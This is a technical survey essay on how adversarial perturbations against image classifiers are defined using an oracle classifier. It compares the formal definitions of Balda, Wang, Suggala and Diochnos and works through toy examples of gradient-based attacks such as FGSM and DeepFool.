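# Oracle classifiers as a stand-in for human perception in the definition of adversarial perturbations

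## Adversarial perturbations and the human observer

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output, although a person looking at the changed input sees nothing wrong. The best-known examples are photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these attacks, shows a picture of a robin that VGG-19, an image-recognition network, labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. An adversarial change of no more than 4/255 of each pixel's range makes the network misclassify the picture, but the two versions look alike to a human viewer.

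Anyone can check whether a perturbation changes the model's label by running the model. Checking that a person sees nothing amiss is harder, because a program that searches through thousands of candidate perturbations cannot ask a person about each one. Researchers therefore need a mathematical substitute for the human observer. One candidate is the oracle classifier, an ideal classifier that always gives the correct label for the task. A perturbation then counts as adversarial when it changes the model's label but not the oracle's. Researchers usually equate the oracle with human judgement, and the value of the definition depends on how closely the two agree.

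### Classifiers, scores and perturbations

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and returns one label from a fixed set. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image. These are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

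Most classifiers choose a label by computing a score for each class. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) writes the score of class l for an input x as f_l(x), and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. Neural networks often end in a softmax step, which converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. Scores make an attack practical because they usually change smoothly with the input, whereas the label jumps from one class to another. An attacker who knows the network can therefore calculate whether to raise or lower a given pixel value to reduce the correct class's score.

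The target model f is the trained classifier that the attacker wants to fool. A perturbation η is a list of numbers as long as the input x, and the attacker adds it to x value by value. For the attack to succeed, f must give x + η a different label from x.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show how a faint change can do this using the simplest kind of score, a weighted sum of n input values. An attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by ε × m × n. The rise grows with the number of values, even though no value moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, a single value with an average weight would have to move by about 96 times its entire range to raise the score as much. Deep networks are not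 weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. They used it to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which produced the robin picture. It shifts every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the model's error.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

To keep a perturbation faint, researchers put a limit on its size, and for that they need a norm, a rule that assigns one number to the whole list of changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use:

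- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(η₁² + η₂² + … + ηₙ²).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, max |ηᵢ|, however many values change.

The size limit, epsilon, is the largest perturbation norm the attacker may use. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark and leaderboard, sets epsilon at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. These thresholds come from earlier literature, where they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same.

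A limit of 8/255 lets each of the image's 3,072 values change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, which gives 17 possibilities. Although the limit is tight for each pixel, it leaves up to 17³⁰⁷² possible images to search, a number with about 3,780 digits.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. If the attacker shifts every value by the full 8 steps, the L-infinity norm is 0.031, the L0 norm is 1,024 and the L2 norm is about 1.74. If the attacker instead turns a single black pixel white, the L-infinity norm is 1, the highest possible, the L0 norm is 1 and the L2 norm is about 1.73. A faint change over the whole picture and one white dot are therefore almost the same size in the L2 norm. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms measures human perception of similarity perfectly.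 Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, yet for most images it is a large perturbation in every one of these norms.

Even so, researchers continue to use these limits. The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Researchers cannot check every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images the model still labels correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, uses 8/255 as its default limit and draws on ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the robust models tested at the same limit reach 27–64% accuracy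 under attack and 82–94% on unaltered images.

### The first definitions

The informal definition goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported that an imperceptible, carefully chosen perturbation could change a network's prediction to almost anything. The mathematical version is to find the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network gives x + r a chosen wrong label and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Human perception enters only through an assumption in the surrounding text that changes too small to see do not normally alter the class of the object in the picture.

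For every network and image they tested, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial version of the image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. One of their comparisons, on handwritten digits from MNIST, shows how much the network's errors differed from human ones. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, people could hardly read the digits, yet the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

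Goodfellow and colleagues justified the size limit by the precision of digital images, which often store each value in 8 bits and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. They argued that a classifier should not treat two inputs differently when the difference is too small for the camera or the file to record. In their best-known demonstration, on the ImageNet photograph collection, ε is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the stored image after the network rescales it.

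On MNIST, however, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" sets ε to 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range and a change anyone can see. It justifies this on the grounds that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, and that human observers read the altered digits without difficulty. This early paper therefore uses two human standards, since the altered photograph had to look the same as the original while the digits only had to remain legible.

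### Three requirements in one phrase

"The eye notices nothing" can mean at least three things, which Gilmer and colleagues separated when they listed what an attacker might have to achieve in practice.

A change is imperceptible when a human observer cannot detect it, even with the original at hand. Gilmer and colleagues prefer the word "indistinguishable" because it emphasizes the comparison with a starting point. A change is label-preserving when it does not change the correct label, however visible it is. Their closest category, the content-preserving perturbation, can be stricter. For example, a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person, even if the task has only the label "person". Finally, Gilmer and colleagues call an image "non-suspicious" when an observer who has no original to compare it with takes it for a real, unmodified input.

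Carlini and Wagner made a network mislabel ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see. Making the same kind of change to a photograph of a dog with a badly pasted second head would also be imperceptible, but the result would still look modified because the starting image did.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that pirates who stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that looks for copyrighted video. Viewers notice these changes at once but do not mind, since they can still watch the match. The changes are therefore label-preserving even though they are entirely perceptible.

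An image can look unmodified to a person and still have lost its original label, as a disguise shows. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of people whose faces are on a list of those barred from a building. Cameras check faces against the list, and guards watch for anything suspicious. Someone in a very good mask passes the guards because they see an ordinary face. But the mask shows somebody else's face, so a person asked to name the wearer would give a different name from before.

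Later work also separates the requirements, though not always under the same names. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks without a pixel-based size limit, such as recolouring a background wall. A wall looks natural in many colours, so the new image can keep its label and arouse no suspicion, even though a side-by-side comparison reveals the change. The paper's definition has two separate conditions. The label that human annotators choose most often must be the same for both images, and people's average rating of how modified the altered images look must be within a set tolerance of the rating for real images (0.2 in this study). The paper calls the second condition "imperceptibility", although the informal property behind it concerns an image seen on its own.

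An oracle classifier returns labels, so requiring its answer to stay the same directly expresses label preservation. Balda and colleagues, however, introduce the oracle to represent the naked eye, which detects no notable change. Experiments with people are needed to test whether a perturbation that preserves the oracle's label also goes unnoticed.

### Two uses of the word "oracle"

The literature on adversarial examples uses the word "oracle" for two different things. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, define an oracle as a decision process that generates the true labels for a task. It is specific to that task, has finite knowledge and makes no random errors. For image classification, they say, the oracle is often a group of human annotators.

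Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, use "oracle" in the same way and explain why earlier researchers seldom had to consult one. Those researchers kept each perturbed image close to an image from a labelled dataset and assumed that the label still applied. Song and colleagues could not assume this because they generated new images from scratch. They paid five online workers to label each image and took the majority answer. In a trial on ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority answers matched the dataset's labels.

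In the other usage, the oracle is the model under attack. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) treats the target network as a black-box oracle. The attacker submits inputs and observes the outputs without knowing anything about the network's internals. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a study of what attackers know, includes both ideas. Its "ground-truth function" assigns each input its true label, while its "oracles" give the attacker information, such as the target model's scores or labels for a limited number of queries.

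The attacker wants to change the target model's answer but must leave the true label unchanged, so confusing the target model with the source of true labels would reverse the definition. From here on, "oracle" means only the source of true labels, written g.

### An oracle that is not a person

An oracle in this sense need not be human. Wang and colleagues report an example from computer security, a 2016 study in which Xu and colleagues attacked learned classifiers that sort PDF files into malicious and benign. They began with a malicious file and used genetic programming, a search that repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the promising ones, to find variants that the classifiers would label benign. A variant was useful only if it still did its damage, so they ran each one in Cuckoo, a malware-analysis system that opens the file with a PDF reader inside a virtual machine and records what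 it does, including its calls to the network. If the recorded behaviour matched that of the original file, the variant was still malicious.

The attack always evaded both classifiers it was tested against. Wang and colleagues attribute this to superficial features, such as whether the file has a long comment section, that have no bearing on whether it is malicious. They add that a learned classifier is still needed when such an oracle is available, because running every file in a virtual machine is slow and expensive.

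In this case, each variant must keep the file's true label, and the search can test this by running a program, without relying on human sight. With photographs, the attacker has no such program because, as Balda and colleagues note, the oracle function is generally unknown.

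## The requirement that the oracle's answer stays the same

Balda and colleagues write the oracle version of the definition as an attacker's search for a perturbation that changes the target model's label but not the oracle's. Each of these two conditions is an inequality on a margin, which is a classifier's score for one class minus its highest score for any other class.

### The two margins

Take a clean input x, and let k be the label that the target model gives it. For every class l, the target model has a score f_l and the oracle has a score g_l. Under a perturbation η, the two margins of class k are

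L_f(x, η) = f_k(x + η) − max f_l(x + η)

L_g(x, η) = g_k(x + η) − max g_l(x + η)

where each maximum runs over all classes l other than k. The attacker has to find an η for which L_f(x, η) < 0 and L_g(x, η) > 0.

If L_f is negative, another class scores higher than k, so the target model no longer predicts k. If L_g is positive, the oracle scores k highest, so its label is k. Suppose the target model labels a photograph "cat". On the altered photograph, its scores for cat, dog and fox are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while the oracle's are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. Then L_f is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 and L_g is 0.9 − 0.06 = 0.84, so the perturbation solves the problem.

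A human annotator names a class but does not produce scores. The definition still applies because it uses only the sign of L_g, which depends only on which class ranks first. Any scores that rank the annotator's choice highest will therefore work.

The same pair of inequalities appears in an earlier paper by the same group, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar's *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018). In the later paper, Balda and colleagues call L_g > 0 the "undetectability constraint".

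### An example with two input values

The two inequalities can be checked by hand in a small example. Each input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, and there are two classes, A and B. The target model's margin for A is x1 + 3 × x2, and the oracle's margin for A is x1. Each answers A when its margin is positive and B when it is negative. On the clean input (1, 0) both margins equal 1, so both answer A.

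The change (0, −0.4) moves the input to (1, −0.4). The target model's margin falls to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the oracle's margin stays at 1, so the change flips the model's prediction without changing the oracle's label. This happens because the target model gives x2 three times the weight of x1, while the oracle ignores x2.

The change (0, −100) also solves the problem. It changes the target model's margin to −299 and again leaves the oracle's at 1. Every input with x1 above 0 and x2 below −x1/3 is a solution, so solutions can be arbitrarily far from the original input. If x2 were the brightness of the background behind a handwritten digit, a person would easily see a change of this size and still read the digit. The inequality L_g > 0 preserves the label without limiting how visible the change is, so "undetectability constraint" is too strong a name for it.

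### When the model is wrong to begin with

Both margins are for k, the label that the target model gave the clean input. Balda and colleagues explain L_g > 0 as the requirement that the perturbation does not change the oracle's answer. This matches the formula only if the oracle also labels the clean input k, that is, if L_g(x, 0) > 0, which the problem does not list as a condition.

The clean input (1, −1) shows what can happen without this requirement. The target model's margin for A is 1 − 3 = −2, so it labels the input B, while the oracle labels it A. Now k is B, and the attacker needs an input that the oracle labels B and the target model labels A. Adding (−1.5, 1.5) gives (−0.5, 0.5), where the target model's margin for A is 1 and the oracle's is −0.5. This solves the problem as written, but it changes the oracle's label from A to B.

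Repairing the formula by requiring the oracle to give both inputs the same label, whatever that label is, would make it count some corrections as adversarial. For example, the change (0, 1) moves (1, −1) to (1, 0). The oracle labels both inputs A, while the target model's label changes from B to A, so the perturbation corrects a mistake. The formula in terms of k excludes this case, because any solution to it is an input that the oracle labels k and the target model does not. The target model is therefore always wrong on the perturbed input.

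The simplest solution is to require the network and the oracle to agree on the clean input as well. Balda and colleagues do this in their experiments by counting only images that the network labels correctly before the attack. If the dataset's labels are the oracle's answers, the two readings of the constraint then coincide.

### Other definitions that keep a labelling function

Several other papers define adversarial examples using a function that supplies true labels, but they differ in what they compare. In the rest of this section, f(x) and g(x) without a subscript are the labels the target model and the oracle give to x, and x′ is the perturbed input x + η.

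Wang and colleagues require that the classifier's outputs f(x) and f(x′) differ, that the oracle's outputs g(x) and g(x′) be the same, and that x′ be close to x as the oracle measures distance. To define this distance, they split the oracle into two steps. It first extracts features from the input and then applies a simple decision rule to them, and the distance is between the features of x and those of x′. They do not use pixel distance because someone deciding whether a handwritten digit is a 0 doesn't need to consider the background pixels. For human vision, they cite neuroscience research that describes the brain as building a series of representations of an object and classifying it at the last stage.

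This extra condition excludes the change (0, −100) if the oracle extracts both x1 and x2, because the distance between (1, 0) and (1, −100) is then large. If the oracle extracts only x1, the distance is zero and the condition allows the change. Extracting only x1 fits the paper better, since Wang and colleagues stress that the oracle measures differences that matter for the classification task. But such a distance leaves out whatever the labelling does not depend on, including differences that a person can plainly see.

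Wang and colleagues also give a simplified definition without the condition on labels. It assumes that the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, which they consider implicit in most earlier work. They argue that two inputs within the distance limit then have the same label with probability 1. Continuity almost everywhere, in the usual sense, is not enough for this. The oracle in the example is continuous everywhere except on the line x1 = 0, but with a distance limit of 0.5, an input with x1 = 0.1 and one with x1 = −0.1 are close together and have different labels. The probability is 1 only if inputs hardly ever occur near the line on both sides. The paper's theorems on when a model is robust use the more general definition, which keeps the condition on labels.

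Wang and colleagues' formal definition doesn't require the model to classify the clean input correctly, although their informal description starts from a correctly classified sample. Under a literal reading of the formal definition, the change from (1, −1) to (1, 0) therefore counts as an adversarial example, even though it corrects the model's error.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, close this gap. For a task with two classes they take a "base classifier", such as the human visual system, and require that

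- the perturbation's norm is at most ε,
- the model agrees with the base classifier on the clean input,
- the base classifier gives the perturbed input the same label as the clean one, and
- the model gives the perturbed input a different label.

They treat a disagreement on the clean input as an ordinary classification error, so it does not count towards the model's adversarial risk, which is the fraction of inputs that an attacker can perturb successfully.

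Suggala and colleagues insisted on the unchanged label because of a dispute over whether a classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Some researchers had argued that it cannot, which would be surprising if people are both. Suggala and colleagues trace the conflict to a definition that requires the same answer everywhere within ε of an input. When two inputs less than ε apart have different true labels, an accurate classifier must give them different answers, and that definition counts this as a failure.

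*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions by what they compare f(x′) with. In a "prediction change" definition, an attack succeeds if f(x′) differs from f(x). In a "corrupted instance" definition, f(x′) must differ from g(x), the true label of the clean input. In an "error region" definition, f(x′) must differ from g(x′), the true label of the perturbed input. All three also limit the distance between x and x′.

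The definitions coincide if the model labels the clean inputs correctly and nearby inputs have the same true label. Diochnos and colleagues call these assumptions initial correctness and truth proximity. Without truth proximity, the differences can be large. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that check certain bits of a string and answer 1 only if all of those bits are 1. If a learned rule checks 20 bits, changing its answer on a random string takes about 10 bit flips on average, according to their formula for prediction change. If the true rule checks only 2 bits, at most 3 flips on average are enough to reach a string on which the learned rule is wrong. The learned rule answers 0 on almost every string, so an attacker can often make it wrong by changing the true answer to 1.

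Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error region definition because every successful attack under it produces a real mistake. It also gives the sensible result that a perfect model, where f and g are the same function, has no adversarial examples. Under the other two definitions, such a model can still count as fragile.

This preference has a drawback for anyone who wants to capture "a person sees nothing amiss". In the two-value example, the change (−1.2, 0.5) moves (1, 0) to (−0.2, 0.5). The oracle's answer becomes B, while the target model's margin is 1.3 and its answer remains A. Under the error region definition, this is an attack if the distance limit allows it, even though the oracle's label has changed. The constraint from Balda and colleagues excludes it.

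| Definition | f(x′) must differ from | Condition on the oracle | Model must be right on x | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balda and colleagues | f(x) | g(x′) equals f(x) | No | None |
| Wang and colleagues | f(x) | g(x′) equals g(x) | No | Distance between the oracle's features |
| Suggala and colleagues | g(x) | g(x′) equals g(x) | Yes | Norm |
| Diochnos and colleagues, error region | g(x′) | None | No | Distance between inputs |
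| Prediction change | f(x) | None | No | Distance between inputs |
| Corrupted instance | g(x) | None | No | Distance between inputs |

Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) mentions that some authors use a "more stringent" definition, in which the true function must give the clean and the perturbed input the same label. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use separate functions for the two tasks that Balda and colleagues assign to the oracle. A ground-truth function only supplies labels, while a "human-like distinguisher" tries to output 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for a benign one. In this scheme, norms and similarity measures approximate the distinguisher.

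### Replacing the oracle with a size limit

An attacker cannot solve the original problem directly because the oracle for an image task is unknown, so nobody can compute L_g. Balda and colleagues also point out that L_f can be non-convex for a neural network, so a search can get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but far from the best.

They therefore replace both inequalities. They replace L_g > 0 with a size limit, ‖η‖_p ≤ ε, where ε is small enough that an observer should not notice the change. The p-norm ‖η‖_p is (|η₁|^p + … + |ηₙ|^p)^(1/p), which is the L2 norm for p = 2 and approaches the L-infinity norm as p grows.

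In place of L_f they put a linear approximation. Let m be the target model's margin on the clean input, L_f(x, 0), and let G be the gradient of the margin there. The gradient is a list with one slope Gᵢ for each input value, and the slope is the rate at which the margin changes as that value rises. For a small perturbation the margin is then roughly

m + G₁η₁ + G₂η₂ + … + Gₙηₙ

The attacker now looks for a perturbation that stays within the size limit and makes this sum negative. The problem is convex, and standard methods solve it efficiently.

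Sometimes no such perturbation exists. Under the L-infinity norm, every ηᵢ lies between −ε and ε, so each term Gᵢηᵢ is at least −ε|Gᵢ|. The whole sum can therefore fall no lower than m − ε(|G₁| + … + |Gₙ|). For other norms, a general result called Hölder's inequality puts the lowest value at m − ε‖G‖_q, where q = p/(p − 1). The norm with exponent q is the dual of the norm with exponent p. The dual of the L-infinity norm is the sum of absolute values, and the L2 norm is its own dual. It follows that the problem has no solution if

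ε‖G‖_q < m

In the two-value example, m is 1 and G is (1, 3), so the absolute slopes add up to 4. Under the L-infinity norm, fooling the model requires an ε above 1/4, because at exactly 1/4 the margin can only fall to zero, which is a tie. Under the L2 norm, ‖G‖ is √10, so the threshold is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

These thresholds are exact because the example's margin is linear. For a neural network, the condition applies only to the linear approximation of the margin. The true margin may curve downwards. If it does, a perturbation below the threshold can still make the network misclassify the input.

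The threshold m/‖G‖_q is also a rough measure of how hard a model is to fool, and Balda and colleagues average it over test images to compare networks. On CIFAR-10, the more accurate of two networks was easier to fool. A DenseNet with a test error of 5.2% had an average threshold of 0.002, compared with 0.004 for a Network in Network model with a test error of 13.8%. A stronger, iterative attack gave the same ranking. It needed an ε of 0.010 to fool the DenseNet on more than 99% of the images it had labelled correctly, and 0.018 for the other network.

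### Two attacks from one problem

Because the problem may have no solution, Balda and colleagues keep one condition and come as close as they can to meeting the other. Each choice of which condition to keep leads to a version of a different well-known attack.

If the size limit stays, the attacker minimises the approximate margin within it. The best perturbation is

ηᵢ = −ε × sign(Gᵢ) × |Gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖G‖_q^(q−1)

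where sign(Gᵢ) is 1 for a positive slope and −1 for a negative one. Under the L-infinity norm q is 1, and the formula reduces to ηᵢ = −ε × sign(Gᵢ). Every input value moves by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. If the attacker puts the negative of the training loss in place of the margin, the result is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

For the clean input (1, 0) and ε = 0.3, the perturbation is (−0.3, −0.3). The target model's margin at (0.7, −0.3) is −0.2 and the oracle's is 0.7, so the attack succeeds. With ε = 0.2, the same formula leads to (0.8, −0.2), where the target model's margin is still 0.2, so even the best possible perturbation of that size does not fool the model.

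If the condition on the target model stays, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that brings the approximate margin down to zero:

ηᵢ = −m × sign(Gᵢ) × |Gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖G‖_q^q

The formula in Balda and colleagues has the exponent q − 1 in the denominator where it should have q. In the example, their version gives (−1, −1) under the L-infinity norm, which is four times as large as necessary. The corrected formula gives (−0.25, −0.25), which reduces the target model's margin to exactly zero. It matches the formula in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), the paper that introduced this attack.

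DeepFool repeats the step until the label changes, each time making a new linear approximation at the current point and moving to the approximate boundary between two classes. Because the procedure often ends on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. In the example, this gives a perturbation of (−0.255, −0.255), with a target-model margin of −0.02 and an oracle margin of 0.745.

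With more than two classes, a single step from Balda and colleagues' formula can differ from a DeepFool step. The margin L_f compares class k with the highest-scoring rival, whereas DeepFool steps toward the rival whose boundary is nearest. Suppose one rival scores 1 point below k and the gap between their scores has a gradient of dual norm 1, while another scores 2 points below k and the gradient of its gap has dual norm 4. The first rival has the higher score, but its boundary is at a distance of 1, while the second rival's is at 2/4 = 0.5, so DeepFool steps toward the second.

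The size of the change an observer must overlook depends on the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the L2 norm of each perturbation as a share of the image's L2 norm. For CaffeNet, a network for ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.27%. Those from the fast gradient sign method averaged 3.5%, with ε set to the smallest value at which the network mislabelled 90% of the images. But DeepFool does not limit the size of its perturbations. It returns the smallest one it can find, which may be large if the network is robust on that image. Balda and colleagues therefore warn that such a perturbation might be perceptible.

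Repeating the linear step can also improve the attack that keeps the size limit. Balda and colleagues take T steps of size ε/T and compute a new gradient before each one, so the total never exceeds ε. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this version fooled networks more often than DeepFool at the same size limit. The extra computation reduces the error from the linear approximation but not from the other replacement, because the attack still uses no information about the oracle.

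### What the size limit assumes

The perturbations with ‖η‖_p ≤ ε form a ball around the clean input. Under the L2 norm the ball is round, and under the L-infinity norm it is a square, a cube or the equivalent in more dimensions. A size limit can stand in for the oracle only if the whole ball lies inside the region of inputs that the oracle labels k, which means that L_g(x, η) > 0 for every η in the ball.

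For the clean input (1, 0) and the L-infinity norm, the lowest value of x1 in the ball is 1 − ε, so the oracle's label stays the same for any ε below 1. Fooling the target model requires an ε above 0.25. A limit between 0.25 and 1 therefore allows successful attacks and guarantees that they all preserve the label.

This range exists only because the target model and the oracle weigh the inputs differently. If the target model's margin were also x1, changing its label would take an ε above 1, which would also change the oracle's label.

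The guarantee fails above ε = 1. With ε = 1.2, the sign formula gives the perturbation (−1.2, −1.2), which moves the input to (−0.2, −1.2). The target model's margin there is −3.8 and the oracle's is −0.2, so both classify the input as B. An evaluation that checks only the size of the perturbation and the change in the model's label would record a successful attack, even though the new label is correct. Other attacks of the same size, such as (0, −1.2), preserve the oracle's label, but nothing in the formula favors them.

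The safe limit also varies between inputs. For the clean input (0.1, 0), the oracle's label is sure to stay the same only for ε below 0.1. A limit of 0.3, well within the safe range for (1, 0), allows the sign formula to reach (−0.2, −0.3), where the oracle's label is B. Benchmarks usually apply one ε to every image in a dataset, so that ε is safe for the whole dataset only if it is safe for the image closest to a change of label.

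A size limit can also be too strict. At ε = 0.3, it excludes the change (0, −0.4), which makes the model misclassify the input without changing the oracle's answer. If the ball of allowed perturbations lies inside the oracle's region, every successful attack in the ball solves the original problem, but many other solutions lie outside it. A model that classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball may therefore still fail on a larger one that preserves the label.

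Suggala and colleagues formalize the assumption as a "margin condition", which requires that the probability of drawing an input within ε of a differently labelled point is zero. The labels come from a Bayes optimal classifier, which always gives the most probable label and so has the lowest possible error rate. The margin condition is a probabilistic form of Diochnos and colleagues' truth proximity.

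The requirement that the label stays the same matters for training as well as for attacks. Suggala and colleagues consider training that minimises a sum of ordinary error and adversarial risk. If the definition of adversarial risk includes this requirement, and the labels come from a Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible result of this training is also Bayes optimal, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. If the definition only limits the size of the perturbation, the same conclusion holds under the margin condition. But if no Bayes optimal classifier satisfies the margin condition, giving enough weight to adversarial risk makes the resulting classifier less accurate than it could be.

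Suggala and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two input values, drawn from two squares with sides of length 2 centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). In the right-hand square 70% of the labels are 1, and in the left-hand square 70% are −1. The best rule predicts the sign of x1 and is wrong 30% of the time. Every input is at least 1 away from the line x1 = 0, so the margin condition holds for ε up to 1 in the L-infinity norm. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 samples with the size-limited risk. The error rate was 30% for every ε up to 1, but for larger ε it could exceed 30% when the adversarial risk had a large weight.

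Nobody can work out the distance to the nearest change of label this way for photographs. Suggala and colleagues did not establish whether MNIST and CIFAR-10 satisfy the margin condition at the perturbation limits researchers normally use. Testing this requires experiments with people.

### No oracle in the experiments

In their classification experiments, Balda and colleagues attacked two networks trained on MNIST and two trained on CIFAR-10. They compared their own attacks with the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool, another iterative attack and random noise. They mainly measured the fooling ratio, the percentage of correctly labelled images that the network mislabels after the attack. They plotted it against ε and also reported each network's average robustness. None of these measurements involves L_g, and they used neither human raters nor a second network as the oracle. They describe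 a sufficiently small L-infinity limit as a common way to model undetectability.

The earlier paper, *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, takes the same approach. Its evidence about human sight is a figure with six pairs of images, including a handwritten nine that the network classifies as a zero and a cat that it classifies as a dog. The paper does not report how many perturbed images kept their label or went unnoticed.

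The later paper also covers regression, where a model outputs numbers instead of a class, such as the colours for a black-and-white photograph. The constraint on the oracle's label has no direct equivalent in regression, so Balda and colleagues write the condition as "η is imperceptible" and then replace it with the same size limit. For the colouring network, they say the original and adversarial images are nearly identical, but again report no test with observers.

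## When a model is robust relative to the oracle's features

Wang and colleagues kept the oracle in their mathematics and asked when a model has no adversarial examples. Their answer depends on which features of the input the model and the oracle use. They also presented this theory at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations as *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Samples* (2017).

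### Splitting each classifier into features and a rule

Wang and colleagues split the target model, like the oracle, into feature extraction and a simple decision rule. In a deep network, feature extraction covers every layer before the classification layer. In other models, it can be a selection step that discards some input values.

For human vision, Wang and colleagues cite neuroscience research on the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas (V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex) that primates use to recognise objects. By the end of the chain, a linear classifier or something equally simple can separate the objects. A neuron could do this in one step by comparing a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. This research supports the division into two steps, but it does not list the features people use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is hard to obtain when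 the oracle is a human annotator.

Let d_f(x, x′) be the distance between the features the target model extracts from x and x′, and let d_g(x, x′) be the distance between the features the oracle extracts from them. If two images differ only in what the oracle ignores, d_g is zero.

### Why not use the oracle itself?

If researchers can model the oracle, they could use that model as the classifier and would not need a target model. Wang and colleagues consider this objection for malware and reply that a learned classifier is faster than an oracle such as the Cuckoo system.

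This is a good answer for PDF files, because Cuckoo is a working program whose main drawback is that it runs slowly. There is no such program for human vision, which is Wang and colleagues' other example of an oracle that can be modelled. The account of the ventral stream describes how the brain may recognise objects, but it can't be run to produce labels, and Wang and colleagues argue only that modelling such an oracle is possible in theory, though difficult. If someone wrote a program that did this as fast as a neural network, the objection would succeed.

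The theorems do not require such a program. They compare the target model with whatever features the oracle uses, so they can hold even if nobody can list those features. But applying them to a particular network requires the list or a substitute for it.

### Strong-robustness

A target model is "strong-robust" if it gives the same label to nearly all pairs of inputs that the oracle labels alike and places close together:

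P( f(x) = f(x′) | g(x) = g(x′) and d_g(x, x′) < δ_g ) > 1 − α

The vertical bar means "given that", δ_g is the limit on the oracle's distance, and α is the small share of failures that the definition allows. The definition does not require correct labels. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that labels every input 1 is strong-robust but useless.

The definition assumes an oracle that makes no random errors, but human annotators do make them. Suppose an annotator labels a badly written digit as a 3 with probability 0.8 and as a 5 with probability 0.2. Two such annotators, labeling the same image independently, agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An unaltered image would therefore fail the condition g(x) = g(x′) about a third of the time. If each label is instead the majority answer of five annotators, agreement rises to about 0.89.

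### The theorems and the four cases

The main results also assume that the target model is continuous almost everywhere. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that there is a distance δ_f such that two inputs with d_f(x, x′) < δ_f have the same label, f(x) = f(x′), with probability 1.

Under this assumption, their Theorem 4.4 makes the model strong-robust if and only if, for all pairs of inputs,

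d_g(x, x′) < δ_g implies d_f(x, x′) < δ_f

In other words, any two inputs that are close in the oracle's feature space must also be close in the model's. The "if" half follows because a pair that is close for the oracle is then close for the model, and the model gives both inputs the same label by continuity.

Theorem 4.2 uses a stricter condition, topological equivalence, which requires the implication to hold in both directions. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for strong-robustness. Two further theorems cover models that are not continuous almost everywhere. They also require that when two inputs are similar under both the model and the oracle, and the oracle gives them the same label, the model gives them different labels with probability below α.

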